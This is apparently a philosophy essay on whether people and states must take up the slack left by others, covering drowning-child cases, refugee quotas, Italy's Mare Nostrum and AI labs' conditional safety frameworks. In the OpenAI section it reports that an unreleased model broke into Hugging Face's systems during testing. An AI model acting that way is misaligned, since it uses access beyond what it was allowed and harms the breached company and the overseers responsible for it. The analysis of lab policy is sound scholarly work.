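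Suppose a pianist is drowning. If morality is extremely demanding, she acts wrongly by spending her time and money on music while people are starving. Then, by the first step, her love of music gives nobody a duty to rescue her, and the same is true of most of what she lives for. But such things are largely why we assumed at the start that we must rescue people. Cullity concludes that anyone who reasons from that assumption to extreme demands undermines the assumption. He does not claim to have proved it, so an extreme morality with a different basis could survive.

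Cullity infers that we should look at the total sacrifice involved in helping and not treat each new person in need as though he were the first. A person may refuse the sacrifice once the total is substantial enough that others could have a duty to help her avoid it. If losing a close friendship would be bad enough that a bystander ought to help her save it, she need not lose it to take up slack. The total must be substantial because Cullity also thinks it could be wrong not to help someone catch a flight when helping is very easy. Without that condition, his test might allow a complier to leave people in desperate need rather than miss a plane. Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* concludes, according to Brand-Ballard's review of the same title, that people may do much less than the extreme view requires but must do more than most do.

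Brand-Ballard doubts the first step. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river. You own some of the diamonds but stole most of them, and I can easily retrieve the bag but cannot separate its contents. Your interest in your own diamonds is a reason to give you the bag, but the theft is a stronger reason not to, so giving it to you may be wrong. In the same way, an extreme morality could say that the pianist's interest in music still gives us a reason to save her. Her neglect of the poor might count against saving her, but only slightly, since letting her drown would not help them. We might have to choose a more generous person over her if we could save only one, but if she is the only one drowning, we must save her.

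A defender of extreme demands might also object that playing the piano is not wrong in itself, only wrong in a world with so many needy people. Cullity replies that seeking comfort is not wrong in itself either, yet I have no duty to help you break a serious promise just because keeping it would be uncomfortable for you. But if I help you break the promise, I help you wrong the person you made it to, whereas a rescuer who pulls the pianist out of the water takes nothing from the poor. Brand-Ballard's objection to the first step therefore still stands, and Cullity's conclusion is more secure than the argument for it.

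Whether or not the argument succeeds, Cullity's limit does not depend on fair shares. According to Brand-Ballard, Cullity rejects Murphy's view because those who have not defaulted can form a new group and divide the remaining work among themselves. When there are very few of them, each new share is enormous, so dividing the work fairly does not protect them. Cullity's limit protects them according to what they stand to lose, and it would be the same if the others had been unable to help.

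The limit applies to the total of what a person does for all the groups she belongs to. Cullity thinks that passengers must pay their fares, because public transport depends on fares and paying costs them little. But someone need not miss a concert she has looked forward to all year for a political rally that is unlikely to change anything. A person belongs to many groups with worthwhile aims, and if she made even a small contribution to all of them, she would have no time for a life of her own. He applies the same argument to taking up slack. We cooperate partly so that people can lead fulfilling lives, so cooperation cannot require anyone to give up having one. A complier should therefore count what she does across all her projects. Someone who already covers for colleagues at work and absent volunteers at a food bank may reach her limit sooner when a third group runs short of helpers.

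### Counting unfairness as a cost

Horton gives weight to the unfairness of taking up slack, but unlike Murphy, he does not treat it as an absolute bar. He thinks a complier's objection grows stronger as her "more-than-fair-share costs" (the costs beyond those of doing her fair share) rise. These costs are small when Jane goes back for the second child, so the child's life easily outweighs her objection. When they are large, the objection may be decisive even if others would still benefit greatly.

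Stemplowska denies that unfairness alone can make a bearable burden unreasonable when people are in dire need. She agrees with Horton that Jane must save the second child, but they could disagree about someone who has already done several times her fair share and could bear to do more.

An example with invented numbers shows where they would disagree. Meeting a need costs 100 units, and ten agents owe 10 each. Each unit does 5 units of good. Giving becomes harder as a complier gives more, so the moral weight against her *x*th unit is *x*/10, which is 1 for her tenth unit and 5 for her fiftieth. If unfairness counts too, there is an additional weight of (*x* − 10)/10 against each unit above her fair share. She must give a unit if it does at least as much good as the weight against it, but the compliers divide the need equally and never give more than it requires.

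If only cost counts, she may stop at 50 units, where *x*/10 reaches 5. If unfairness also counts, she may stop at 30, where *x*/10 + (*x* − 10)/10 reaches 5. In each cell of the table, the first number is what each complier owes and the second is the need left unmet.

| Compliers | Fair share only | No limit | Cost limit only | Cost and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
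| 5 | 10 / 50 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| 2 | 10 / 80 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 30 / 40 |
| 1 | 10 / 90 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 30 / 70 |

When half the agents default, the fair-share view leaves half the need unmet, while the other three views require the compliers to meet it. The unfairness makes no difference to what anyone owes until only three compliers are left. With two, it leaves 40 units of the need unmet, although meeting it would do 200 units of good and the weighted burden on the two compliers would total only 162. Horton could accept this result to avoid exploiting the conscientious. Stemplowska would say that the two must each give all 50 units if the need is dire.

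Singer's strong principle belongs in the "cost limit only" column if *x*/10 measures how much each loss hurts, because he too lets donors stop where giving hurts as much as it helps. Someone who counted her own losses double would have the same kind of limit but stop at 25 units. Cullity's limit fits none of the columns, because it concerns the total cost and not the cost of the next unit. Giving 20 units has a total weight of 21, and giving 50 has one of 127.5. If a total of 21 were substantial enough to refuse, a lone complier could stop at 20 units and leave 80 unmet.

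The results depend heavily on how much good each unit does. If each unit did 20 units of good instead of 5, a lone complier would have to meet the whole need whether or not unfairness counted. If it did only 1, she could stop at her fair share either way. Horton's and Stemplowska's positions differ mainly in intermediate cases, where the need is serious but meeting it also demands a lot.

The example also assumes that every unit helps by itself. Suppose instead that the 100 units pay for a dam that is useless until it is finished. A lone complier would owe nothing, because the total weight of giving all 100 units, 505, exceeds the total good, 500. Two compliers would still have to give 50 each. Valentini similarly argues that the duty to bring about just institutions becomes less demanding as non-compliance makes the existing situation more unjust.

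### Refugees at the border

Hoesch's position on refugees sets a different kind of limit, based on where the people in need are rather than how much a state has already done for others. Suppose a state's fair share is 6,000 refugees and 9,000 arrive. If it cannot transfer any of them to a safe country that has done less of its share, it must admit all 9,000, but it may then use border policies to try to prevent more from coming.

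The distinction between people at the border and people farther away needs a justification. In a passage that Hoesch quotes, Miller says that someone who arrives at a border makes herself vulnerable to the state, which actively exposes her to harm if it forces her back. He thinks this is less obvious when someone applies for a visa from a distance. Unlike Hoesch, Miller thinks a state that has done its share has only a humanitarian duty to admit the remaining asylum seekers. It must weigh this duty against its citizens' preferences, so the refugees have no right to insist on admission.

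Hoesch's view avoids the problem with Alice, who could walk past a drowning child because she had reached her ceiling. On this view, a state may not turn away the person in front of it if she has nowhere safe to go, however many people it has already admitted. It is like someone who must rescue any child she meets but may choose a route home that avoids the pond. The comparison fails because a state that closes its routes may stop people from reaching safety, while a person who takes another route home does not. Stemplowska adds that barriers discourage people from setting out. Fewer refugees are then on the move, so each state's fair share appears to shrink, although the people who stayed behind may be in as much danger as before.

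Owen also objects that Hoesch's view would give a state already protecting far more than its share of refugees legitimate reasons to aid people smugglers. Since only refugees who arrive can insist on admission, such a state has a reason to help refugees get past other states' barriers.

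## What those who take up the slack may claim from defaulters

Alf may stop making up for his neighbours once he reaches the limit of what morality can demand of him, but the extra rescues he makes before then are still unfair to him. Karnein thinks this unfairness does not affect what a complier must do but counts against the defaulters afterwards, and Finley is inclined to agree with her on the second point. How much the defaulters owe depends on what they have done to the complier.

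### Burden dumping

Suppose John goes home and Jane saves both children. Nobody drowns, but on Finley's account John still commits two wrongs. The children have a *deontic complaint*, because John neglected his duty to help. Jane has a *fairness complaint*, because his neglect left her with more than her fair share. Finley calls this second wrong *burden dumping*. Burden dumping requires fault. If John had collapsed on the bank, Jane would still have had to make both rescues, but she would have had no complaint against him.

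Cohen, Murphy and Miller blame the principle that requires more of Jane, while Finley blames John. The principle still requires John to save one child, and if both adults followed it, they would do equal work. Murphy could reply that both a rule and the people who break it can be unfair. If a tax office made honest taxpayers cover what evaders owe, the honest taxpayers could reasonably complain about both the evaders and the tax office. Finley has no answer to this, because he assumes a duty to take up slack without trying to prove it. But he does answer the worry that such a duty excuses defaulters, since John remains answerable to Jane as well as to the children.

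### Six children and three rescuers

When there are several defaulters, each may be able to say that he made no difference to the complier. In Finley's example, six children are drowning and there are three equally good swimmers, Jones, Smith and a third we can call Ann. Each can easily save two children and none can save more than three, so the fair share is two. Ann saves two, sees that the others intend to do nothing, and saves a third. By then it is too late to save the other three.

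| Who helps | Ann's rescues | Children who drown |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 0 |
| Ann and one other | 3 | 0 |
| Ann alone | 3 | 3 |

Jones admits that she failed the children but denies that she shifted any of her burden onto Ann. She points out that Smith was never going to help, so if Jones had helped, she and Ann would have saved three each, which is how many Ann saved anyway. Smith can say the same about Jones. Both are right about the numbers, yet it seems absurd that Ann has no complaint against either of them.

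Finley's answer begins with causation. He borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who asked how a person who votes for the winner can help bring about a victory that would have happened without her. Goldman compares votes to physical forces, each of which contributes to a movement in its direction even if the others would have been enough. Similarly, Jones's inaction contributes to an unfair division of the work, whatever Smith does. The table supports this, because if Smith had helped, Jones's refusal alone would have given Ann a third rescue. Jones's defence resembles that of a gunman who fires a fatal shot at the same moment as another and points out that the victim would have died anyway.

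A person can contribute to a bad result without being blameworthy, as when a muscle spasm makes a voter mark the wrong name. Finley therefore adds a theory of responsibility from David Brink and Dana Nelkin, on which people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. They must have been able to recognise the wrong and to control what they did, and their circumstances must not excuse them, as a threat might. Jones can try to use this theory too, by arguing that she had no opportunity to lighten Ann's load because only Smith could have made her help count.

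Finley distinguishes reasons to change an outcome from reasons to be willing to do one's part, as in the case of the antidote with two ingredients. Jones could have gone into the water whatever Smith did, and the situation required her to. If she had, Ann would still have made three rescues, but Ann would have had a complaint only against Smith, and Jones would have had the same complaint.

Michael Ridge offers another reply to Jones's excuse. He thinks rescuers and those they rescue should share the burdens that defaulters leave, so that any extra help lightens Ann's load at least slightly. Finley rejects this because it makes the children bear part of a duty that others owe them.

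### Italy's rescues at sea

Italy could make Ann's complaint on a much larger scale. Its government launched Mare Nostrum on 18 October 2013, about two weeks after the shipwreck off Lampedusa, and ended it on 31 October 2014. According to the Italian Navy, the operation was meant to protect lives at sea and to bring smugglers and traffickers to justice.

Finley's figure of some two hundred thousand rescues is too high. The Italian Navy's *Riepilogo attività*, a summary of its operations, lists 156,362 migrants assisted in 2014 up to the end of October, and 11,499 in all of 2013. The total is under 168,000, even including people the navy helped before Mare Nostrum began.

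*Mare Europaeum*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies, puts the cost to Italy at €9 million a month, or about €110 million for the whole operation. The European Commission's *Frontex Joint Operation 'Triton'* (2014) puts the EU's financial support for that operation at €1.8 million, enough for about six days. The EU's border agency also ran two smaller operations to assist Italy.

Triton began on 1 November 2014. Morgese (2014), in *Le operazioni Mare Nostrum e Triton nel Mediterraneo centrale*, reports that the Italian government meant it to replace Mare Nostrum. But the day before it began, the EU's home affairs commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said that it "can not replace Mare Nostrum and does not intend to do so", according to ANSA's *Triton no replacement for Mare Nostrum* (2014). An EU memo in Wired-GOV's *Frontex Joint Operation 'Triton'* estimates Triton's budget at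 €2.9 million a month, less than a third of what Italy had been spending. Its main purpose was border control. The Italian Senate's *Le operazioni militari navali nel Mediterraneo* notes that it at first operated within 30 nautical miles of the Italian and Maltese coasts, whereas Mare Nostrum had gone into international waters. In spring 2015 EU leaders tripled its funding, and its area then grew to 138 nautical miles south of Sicily.

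If Italy's fair share had been a fifth of the cost, for example, it would have owed about €22 million. With the EU's €1.8 million subtracted, Italy would have overpaid by about €86 million. Its claim would be smaller than that, though, because some of the money went on catching smugglers, which Italy had its own reasons to do. Other states may also have done part of their share elsewhere, for instance by taking in refugees who had landed in Italy.

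Finley uses the same setting to test the limits of complaints like Italy's. He supposes that so many boats need help that Italy's load would fall only if France and Spain both joined in. If neither does, each can repeat Jones's excuse, and Finley gives the same reply. But states have some choice about which rescues to support. France can therefore add that Spain would have helped only Bulgaria, so Italy's load would have stayed the same even if both had done their part.

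Finley replies that we should consider all the rescues that need doing and everyone who does less than their fair share of them. If Italy would have had less to do had they all complied, it has a complaint against each of them. The excuse works only if the need is so great that full compliance would require the maximum sacrifice from everyone who had to make any.

Italy's complaint does not oblige France to choose Italy's rescues over Bulgaria's, because Bulgaria could complain at the same time, and France might be able to help only one of them. So Italy can demand that France do its part, but not that it send ships to the Strait of Sicily.

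### Complaints about the duty itself

Finley directs the whole complaint at the defaulter. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks a person can also have a justified complaint about being bound by a duty, even though it really does bind her. She calls such duties objectionable obligations. In a 2024 draft of *Objectionable Obligations*, which appeared in The Philosophical Review in 2026, she compares three cases:

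- A tree falls by accident and injures your elderly parent. You now have to dress the wounds and look after the garden, but you have no moral complaint about this.
- The tree falls because a neighbour negligently left it standing. Your duties are the same, but you may resent the neighbour, who owes you an apology as well as your parent.
- The neighbour is just as negligent, but the tree stays up. Your parent walks out to sketch it, trips over a stone and suffers the same injuries. The negligence is again a cause of your duties, but you have no complaint about them.

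The neighbour is equally negligent in the last two cases, so Moreau infers that your complaint cannot be only about the negligence. In the second case you have to repair the kind of harm that made it wrong to leave the tree standing, whereas preventing people from sketching dangerous trees is not why anyone removes them.

Jane's duty resembles the duty in the second case. John's departure was wrong because the second child needed him, and Jane now has to meet that need. Moreau suggests that a duty to take up slack might be an objectionable obligation, and that if so, we cannot conclude from its unfairness that it doesn't exist. This directly challenges Murphy's compliance condition. But it doesn't answer Miller's argument about the defaulter's responsibility, and it shows only that such a duty is possible.

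Finley could agree with Moreau about all three cases by saying that the neighbour dumps a burden on you in the second and that you are merely unlucky in the third. The two accounts differ when the duty turns out to involve no extra work. Suppose a lifeguard arrives just as Jane turns back towards the water. On Finley's account, she has no fairness complaint, because John has added nothing to her work. On Moreau's, she might still deserve an apology, because John's default had briefly bound her to do his rescue.

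Objectionable obligations are harder to fit into a theory such as Scanlon's contractualism, which considers everyone's complaints in working out what people owe one another. If a principle survives that test, no complaint seems to be left over. In an earlier draft of *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau treats this as a problem for the theory. A contractualist could answer that the surviving principle may require Jane to save the child and John to make it up to her, so that what he owes her still reflects her complaint.

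The complaint also affects who may blame a complier who refuses to do more. Moreau thinks people whose failures created an objectionable obligation are in no position to criticise someone for neglecting it, although the people to whom she owes it may. If Jane goes home after one rescue, the second child's parents can reproach her but John cannot. Similarly, EU states that had done less than their share could hardly reproach Italy for ending Mare Nostrum. In a statement republished by the civil liberties group Statewatch, Amnesty International, which was not a defaulter, warned that Triton was unfit for search and rescue and that more people might die at sea.

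People who always do the rescuing have a further complaint. Moreau describes rescue workers in poor districts where badly maintained roads and railways keep causing accidents. By doing their duty, the workers help maintain an arrangement in which others leave such rescues to them. Moreau thinks the rest of us have a duty to change the circumstances so that these workers no longer have unfair duties, but she does not conclude that the workers may stop doing the rescues.

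### Compensation

Finley does not say how much compensation defaulters might owe. Suppose John could have saved the second child at the cost of a £50 pair of shoes, whereas Jane ruins a £450 watch doing it. A payment of £50 would cancel what John gained by leaving but still leave Jane £400 worse off, while £450 would cover her whole loss. The larger sum fits Finley's account better, since John wronged Jane by imposing a £450 burden on her. He could also have avoided the extra cost by rescuing the child himself.

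The case of the six children needs a different method. If we measure how much each defaulter's refusal added to Ann's work, we get zero for both Jones and Smith, and Ann gets no compensation for a rescue she made only because of them. We have to consider their failures together and then divide the cost, presumably in half because they behaved alike. If Smith has no money, we could treat them like joint debtors and let Ann claim the whole amount from Jones.

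In the earlier draft of *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau argues that the payment is for a "normative loss", which a person suffers because someone else's wrong has placed her under a duty. Material losses might be a way to measure the payment, though it is not really for them. An apology may be a better remedy for a normative loss than money. She also suggests that a token payment can be worth making, because it acknowledges that the work was not the complier's alone to do.

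John might answer that nobody made Jane go back. That reply has some force on the fair-share view, which treats the second rescue as generosity. Even so, a neighbour who feeds another man's neglected children could still reasonably send him the bill. If Jane had a duty to go back, John's reply has no force. Moreau makes a related point about women who look after relatives because nobody else will. If we call their work heroic and deny that it is a duty, any harm they suffer starts to look like the result of their own choice.

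Jane cannot make the rescue conditional on payment, because the child owes her nothing and cannot wait while she negotiates. But she may have to do more if she is sure to collect on her claim against John. Suppose she need not lose more than £500 to save the second child, and saving him would cost her £700. She is excused if John will probably refuse to repay her, but not if he is certain to repay £300, because she would then lose only £400. Italy asked for help while its operation was running, but the €1.8 million it received hardly reduced the burden.

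### Forcing compliers to do more

Miller thinks bystanders may threaten to damage John's camera to make him rescue a child, but may not do the same to Jane once she has done her part. Owen has defended a more permissive view about refugees. On that view, states do not wrong another state by forcing it to do its fair share, as long as this does not make protection less effective. If that does not bring enough help, they may also force a state to take up the slack, provided that it faces proportionately lower penalties than defaulters do.

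Stemplowska doubts the condition about penalties. Suppose ten states each leave 10,000 people in danger, and one complier could save all 100,000. The complier's task is more urgent than any single defaulter's, so threatening it with a heavier penalty might be justified. Authorities also have to consider how likely they are to catch an offender and how much a penalty would hurt, so the size of a penalty need not reflect the size of the wrong.

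In his later exchange with Hoesch, Owen conceded that a state that has done its share may resist international institutions that try to make it do more. Hoesch's reason is that nobody may force others to do more than they do themselves, and such institutions consist largely of defaulters. Stemplowska observes that this principle would also prevent the institutions from making anyone do even their fair share.

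Stemplowska thinks the duty to take up slack is always enforceable. She imagines two states, Fair, which has done its share of protecting refugees, and Slacker, which has not. The remaining refugees will be protected only if Slacker does it or forces Fair to do it. Since Slacker could protect them itself, it has no right to coerce Fair and wrongs Fair if it does. But Fair may not resist, because it owes the refugees protection and resisting would leave them without it. She compares this to a case in which you could stop a thief from taking your car only by shooting a bystander in the leg. You must let him take it, though he still wrongs you. Fair has two claims to compensation, one for having to take up the slack and one for the coercion.

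Anyone who accepts that Fair has this duty should find it hard to deny that Fair must give way. Stemplowska also claims that Slacker may coerce Fair on the refugees' behalf if Slacker will not help them itself. This is less convincing, because Slacker decides whether that condition is met. Professor Procrastinate cannot excuse himself by predicting that he will put off the review, although his assistant may act on that prediction. Similarly, a third state that has done its share could cite Slacker's refusal to justify putting pressure on Fair, but Slacker cannot. Stemplowska might answer that the refugees would still rather Slacker used force than did nothing.

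It may also matter on whose behalf someone enforces the duty. Moreau suggests that a state that has unfairly left caring to women might still let neglected dependants sue their carers, but should hesitate to prosecute the carers in society's name, because society has not done its part. By the same reasoning, a court that heard refugees' claims against Fair would have better standing than a council of defaulters that fined it.

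If Slacker can make Fair take on its share of refugees, default becomes even more tempting than Cohen feared, unless Slacker has to compensate Fair. Suppose that each state's share is 6 units of refugees and that the strain on a state grows with the square of the number it protects. By defaulting, Slacker avoids 36 units of strain. Fair now protects 12 units of refugees, so its strain rises from 36 to 144, and Slacker would owe it compensation for 108. A government that expected to pay this would do better to protect the refugees itself. But if nobody can force Slacker to admit refugees, probably nobody can force it to pay compensation either.

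## What AI labs say they will do when rivals neglect safety

No authority can make an AI lab do extra safety work because a rival has neglected its own. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but the developers still decide much of what goes into them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before these laws existed, and all three have since explained how their precautions may depend on what other labs do.

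AI labs have mostly written about whether they may do less when others neglect safety, while the tenth adult at the pond wonders whether she must save more than one child because the others have left. Murphy and Singer would both tell her to save at least one, so neither the fair-share view nor the slack-taking view gives a lab a general excuse for doing less than its fair share. The exception is a contribution that becomes useless or harmful because others haven't done their part, like building four metres of flood wall beside another crew's one metre.

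### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

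Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's old commitment as one to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whether or not other developers did the same. If a rival had already released a model that would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, Anthropic would still have had to stop its own model from helping, even though the amateur could use the rival's.

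Under the old policy, safeguards were therefore much like the duty not to poison a river, which applies no matter what others have poured in. The policy also contained no promise to do extra work when rivals did too little, so it was not a policy of taking up slack.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, however, it said it had hoped to influence its rivals by starting a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It counted this as a partial success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

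### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise. It had expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly.

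Anthropic was worried about feasibility too. It had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but it thought a single company might be unable to provide the later ones. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily would undermine the policy's purpose.

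In the new policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total danger depends on several developers, and if one paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet. The argument changes the kind of duty involved, whether or not a lone pause would make the world less safe. The old policy made Anthropic responsible for the danger from its own models, while the new one starts from the danger that the whole industry creates. That makes safety a shared task, in which some developers can neglect their share and leave slack for others to take up.

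Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has had two lists of precautions for each dangerous capability, one that the company plans to follow regardless of what other companies do and one that it thinks the whole industry should follow to keep catastrophic risks low. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends a more demanding standard, under which each developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded teams could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model.

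The industry list is in effect Anthropic's own estimate of a lab's fair share. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the list's recommendations "unilaterally", though it expects to meet some of them anyway, such as those on known biological weapons. Where the lists differ, Anthropic has committed to less than the fair share by that estimate, and how much more it does depends on its rivals.

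Murphy's principle limits how much people who do their share must sacrifice, but it does not let them sacrifice less merely because others neglect theirs. It therefore does not support a lab doing less because its rivals neglect safety. Anthropic could reply that a lab does not neglect its share by failing to do the impossible. That is a good reply for defences that require a government's help, but not for precautions that are only expensive. To justify skipping those, Anthropic would have to argue that they achieve too little when only one lab takes them.

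### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic makes some stronger commitments for particular situations in an appendix to the policy. Two of these concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers a company to have reached that threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

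| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay models to do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make strong arguments of this kind | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
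| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

When Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it is like the adult who reaches the pond at 10.05, before anyone else. Nobody has neglected their share, and she is responsible for the whole rescue until others arrive. But Anthropic's promise ends when it loses its lead, even if the lab that catches up takes no precautions. On the slack-taking view, the first adult's duty stays the same when someone arrives who will not help. On the fair-share view, that person's arrival could reduce her duty from ten children to five, but not to none.

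When all competitors have strong safety measures, there is full compliance. Both views then require Anthropic to do its fair share, which is roughly what it promises. But the promise applies only if *all* relevant competitors have such measures. Suppose five other labs have highly capable models and four can show that they have contained the risk. The fifth lab's neglect is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. Under the fair-share view, Anthropic would still owe its own share, just as Jane still has to save one child after John goes home.

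Under Anthropic's commitment to copy a rival's better safeguard, the only party that might be neglecting its fair share is Anthropic. The rival may be doing its fair share while Anthropic falls short, or it may be doing more than its share, in which case Anthropic is promising to follow a generous rival as long as this is not too burdensome. The slack-taking view instead requires those who do their fair share to do more when others do less.

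None of the three commitments covers the tenth adult's situation, in which other labs can build equally dangerous models and at least one of them neglects safety. For that case Anthropic has its company plans and its own discretion. It says in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list does not cover. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it reworded version 3.1 in April to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom is compatible with the fair-share view, on which doing extra is optional, but the slack-taking view would make pausing a duty, at least when the danger is grave and the pause would help.

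There is a check on how Anthropic uses this discretion. If it judges that the industry is creating a high level of risk but justifies continuing partly because its own models add little, its published Risk Report must compare its precautions with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the board. These requirements make it harder for the company to decide too quickly that doing its own share is pointless, which is the danger Valentini sees in letting people excuse themselves. But the people who approve the argument are still part of Anthropic's governance.

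### Knowing when the commitments apply

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so neither applies when the evidence is mixed.

It is also hard to tell whether a model is highly capable. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than the threshold factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to a private version of the report, calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers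 at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it told US financial regulators that the company had now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic may meet half of the condition for the promise it makes as leader. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

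### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, starts with requirements that do not depend on what competitors do. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage costing hundreds of billions of dollars. For "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI does allow itself an exception to these requirements.

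OpenAI says it may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

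OpenAI reasons that a careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. This resembles a weakest-link good. If anyone can get a recipe for a virus from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to provide one. The reasoning works less well for a danger that arises inside one lab, such as a model that breaks into other companies' systems during testing, because OpenAI's precautions against that danger are useful even if a rival takes none.

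OpenAI's demands for confirmation and a public announcement serve much the same purpose as the conditions under which Valentini excuses John, the shop owner in her example, from a hopeless campaign. But Valentini also expects John to spend some of what he saves on other people in need, and OpenAI's exception has no such requirement. A lab that dropped a pointless safeguard could spend the savings on safety work that others can use, for instance by publishing its research on controlling models.

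The conditions may also give less protection than they seem to if several labs adopt them. Suppose three labs have safeguards at level 8 and a fourth has them at level 2. Each of the three could drop to level 3 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also claim that its cut made no meaningful difference because the dangerous capability was already available elsewhere. Finley's swimmer Jones made the same excuse when she pointed out that Smith was never going to help. But the three cuts together might matter a good deal if the fourth lab's model had few users and theirs had hundreds of millions.

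OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the exception in a single line, "we may adjust our requirements", before listing the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this line.

OpenAI's framework requires it to keep its full safeguards if it cannot confirm that a rival is neglecting safety, whereas Anthropic's policy does not hold it to the full industry standard if it cannot confirm that its rivals are behaving well. OpenAI's promise is therefore stricter when rivals' conduct is uncertain, although its leaders can still change the framework.

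*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had anticipated an update before any model reached that level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model under the framework and said that it needed stronger safeguards.

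Google DeepMind made its framework partly conditional before Anthropic did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented its precautions as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because some of them would benefit society much less if other developers did not take them. It added that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reasoning is close to that behind Anthropic's industry list, and it too lets a lab do less than its fair share when others do less than theirs.

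Conditional promises can leave every lab waiting for the others. Two labs might each promise to take full precautions if they have strong evidence that the other is doing so. Both promises apply if both labs take precautions and can prove it, but if neither does, neither has broken its own policy, even though both have fallen short of what they think the industry should do. Such promises do the most good when a lab is willing to go first, or when someone outside the labs can verify that each is taking precautions.

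### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Version 3.0 disappointed people who had taken the earlier policy as a firm commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change on the day of its release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He also admitted that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

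If Karnofsky is right about the text, Anthropic did not break the letter of its promise. It also changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the old safeguards might have required a pause it was unwilling to make. But a promise to pause when safeguards are not ready is valuable mainly because it holds even when pausing hurts the company. If a company may withdraw it then because competitors have not made the same promise, the promise was always partly conditional, and employees or officials who relied on it had less assurance than they thought. They have a reasonable complaint even if nothing in the policy was false.

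Most readers understood Anthropic's old policy to mean that a rival's neglect made no difference to what Anthropic had to do with its own models. On Karnofsky's reading, enough neglect by rivals could always have led the company to lower its commitments, and version 3.0 of the policy mainly makes this explicit.

### Leading by example

A complier can try to get defaulters to do their share instead of doing it for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that many recruits join the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

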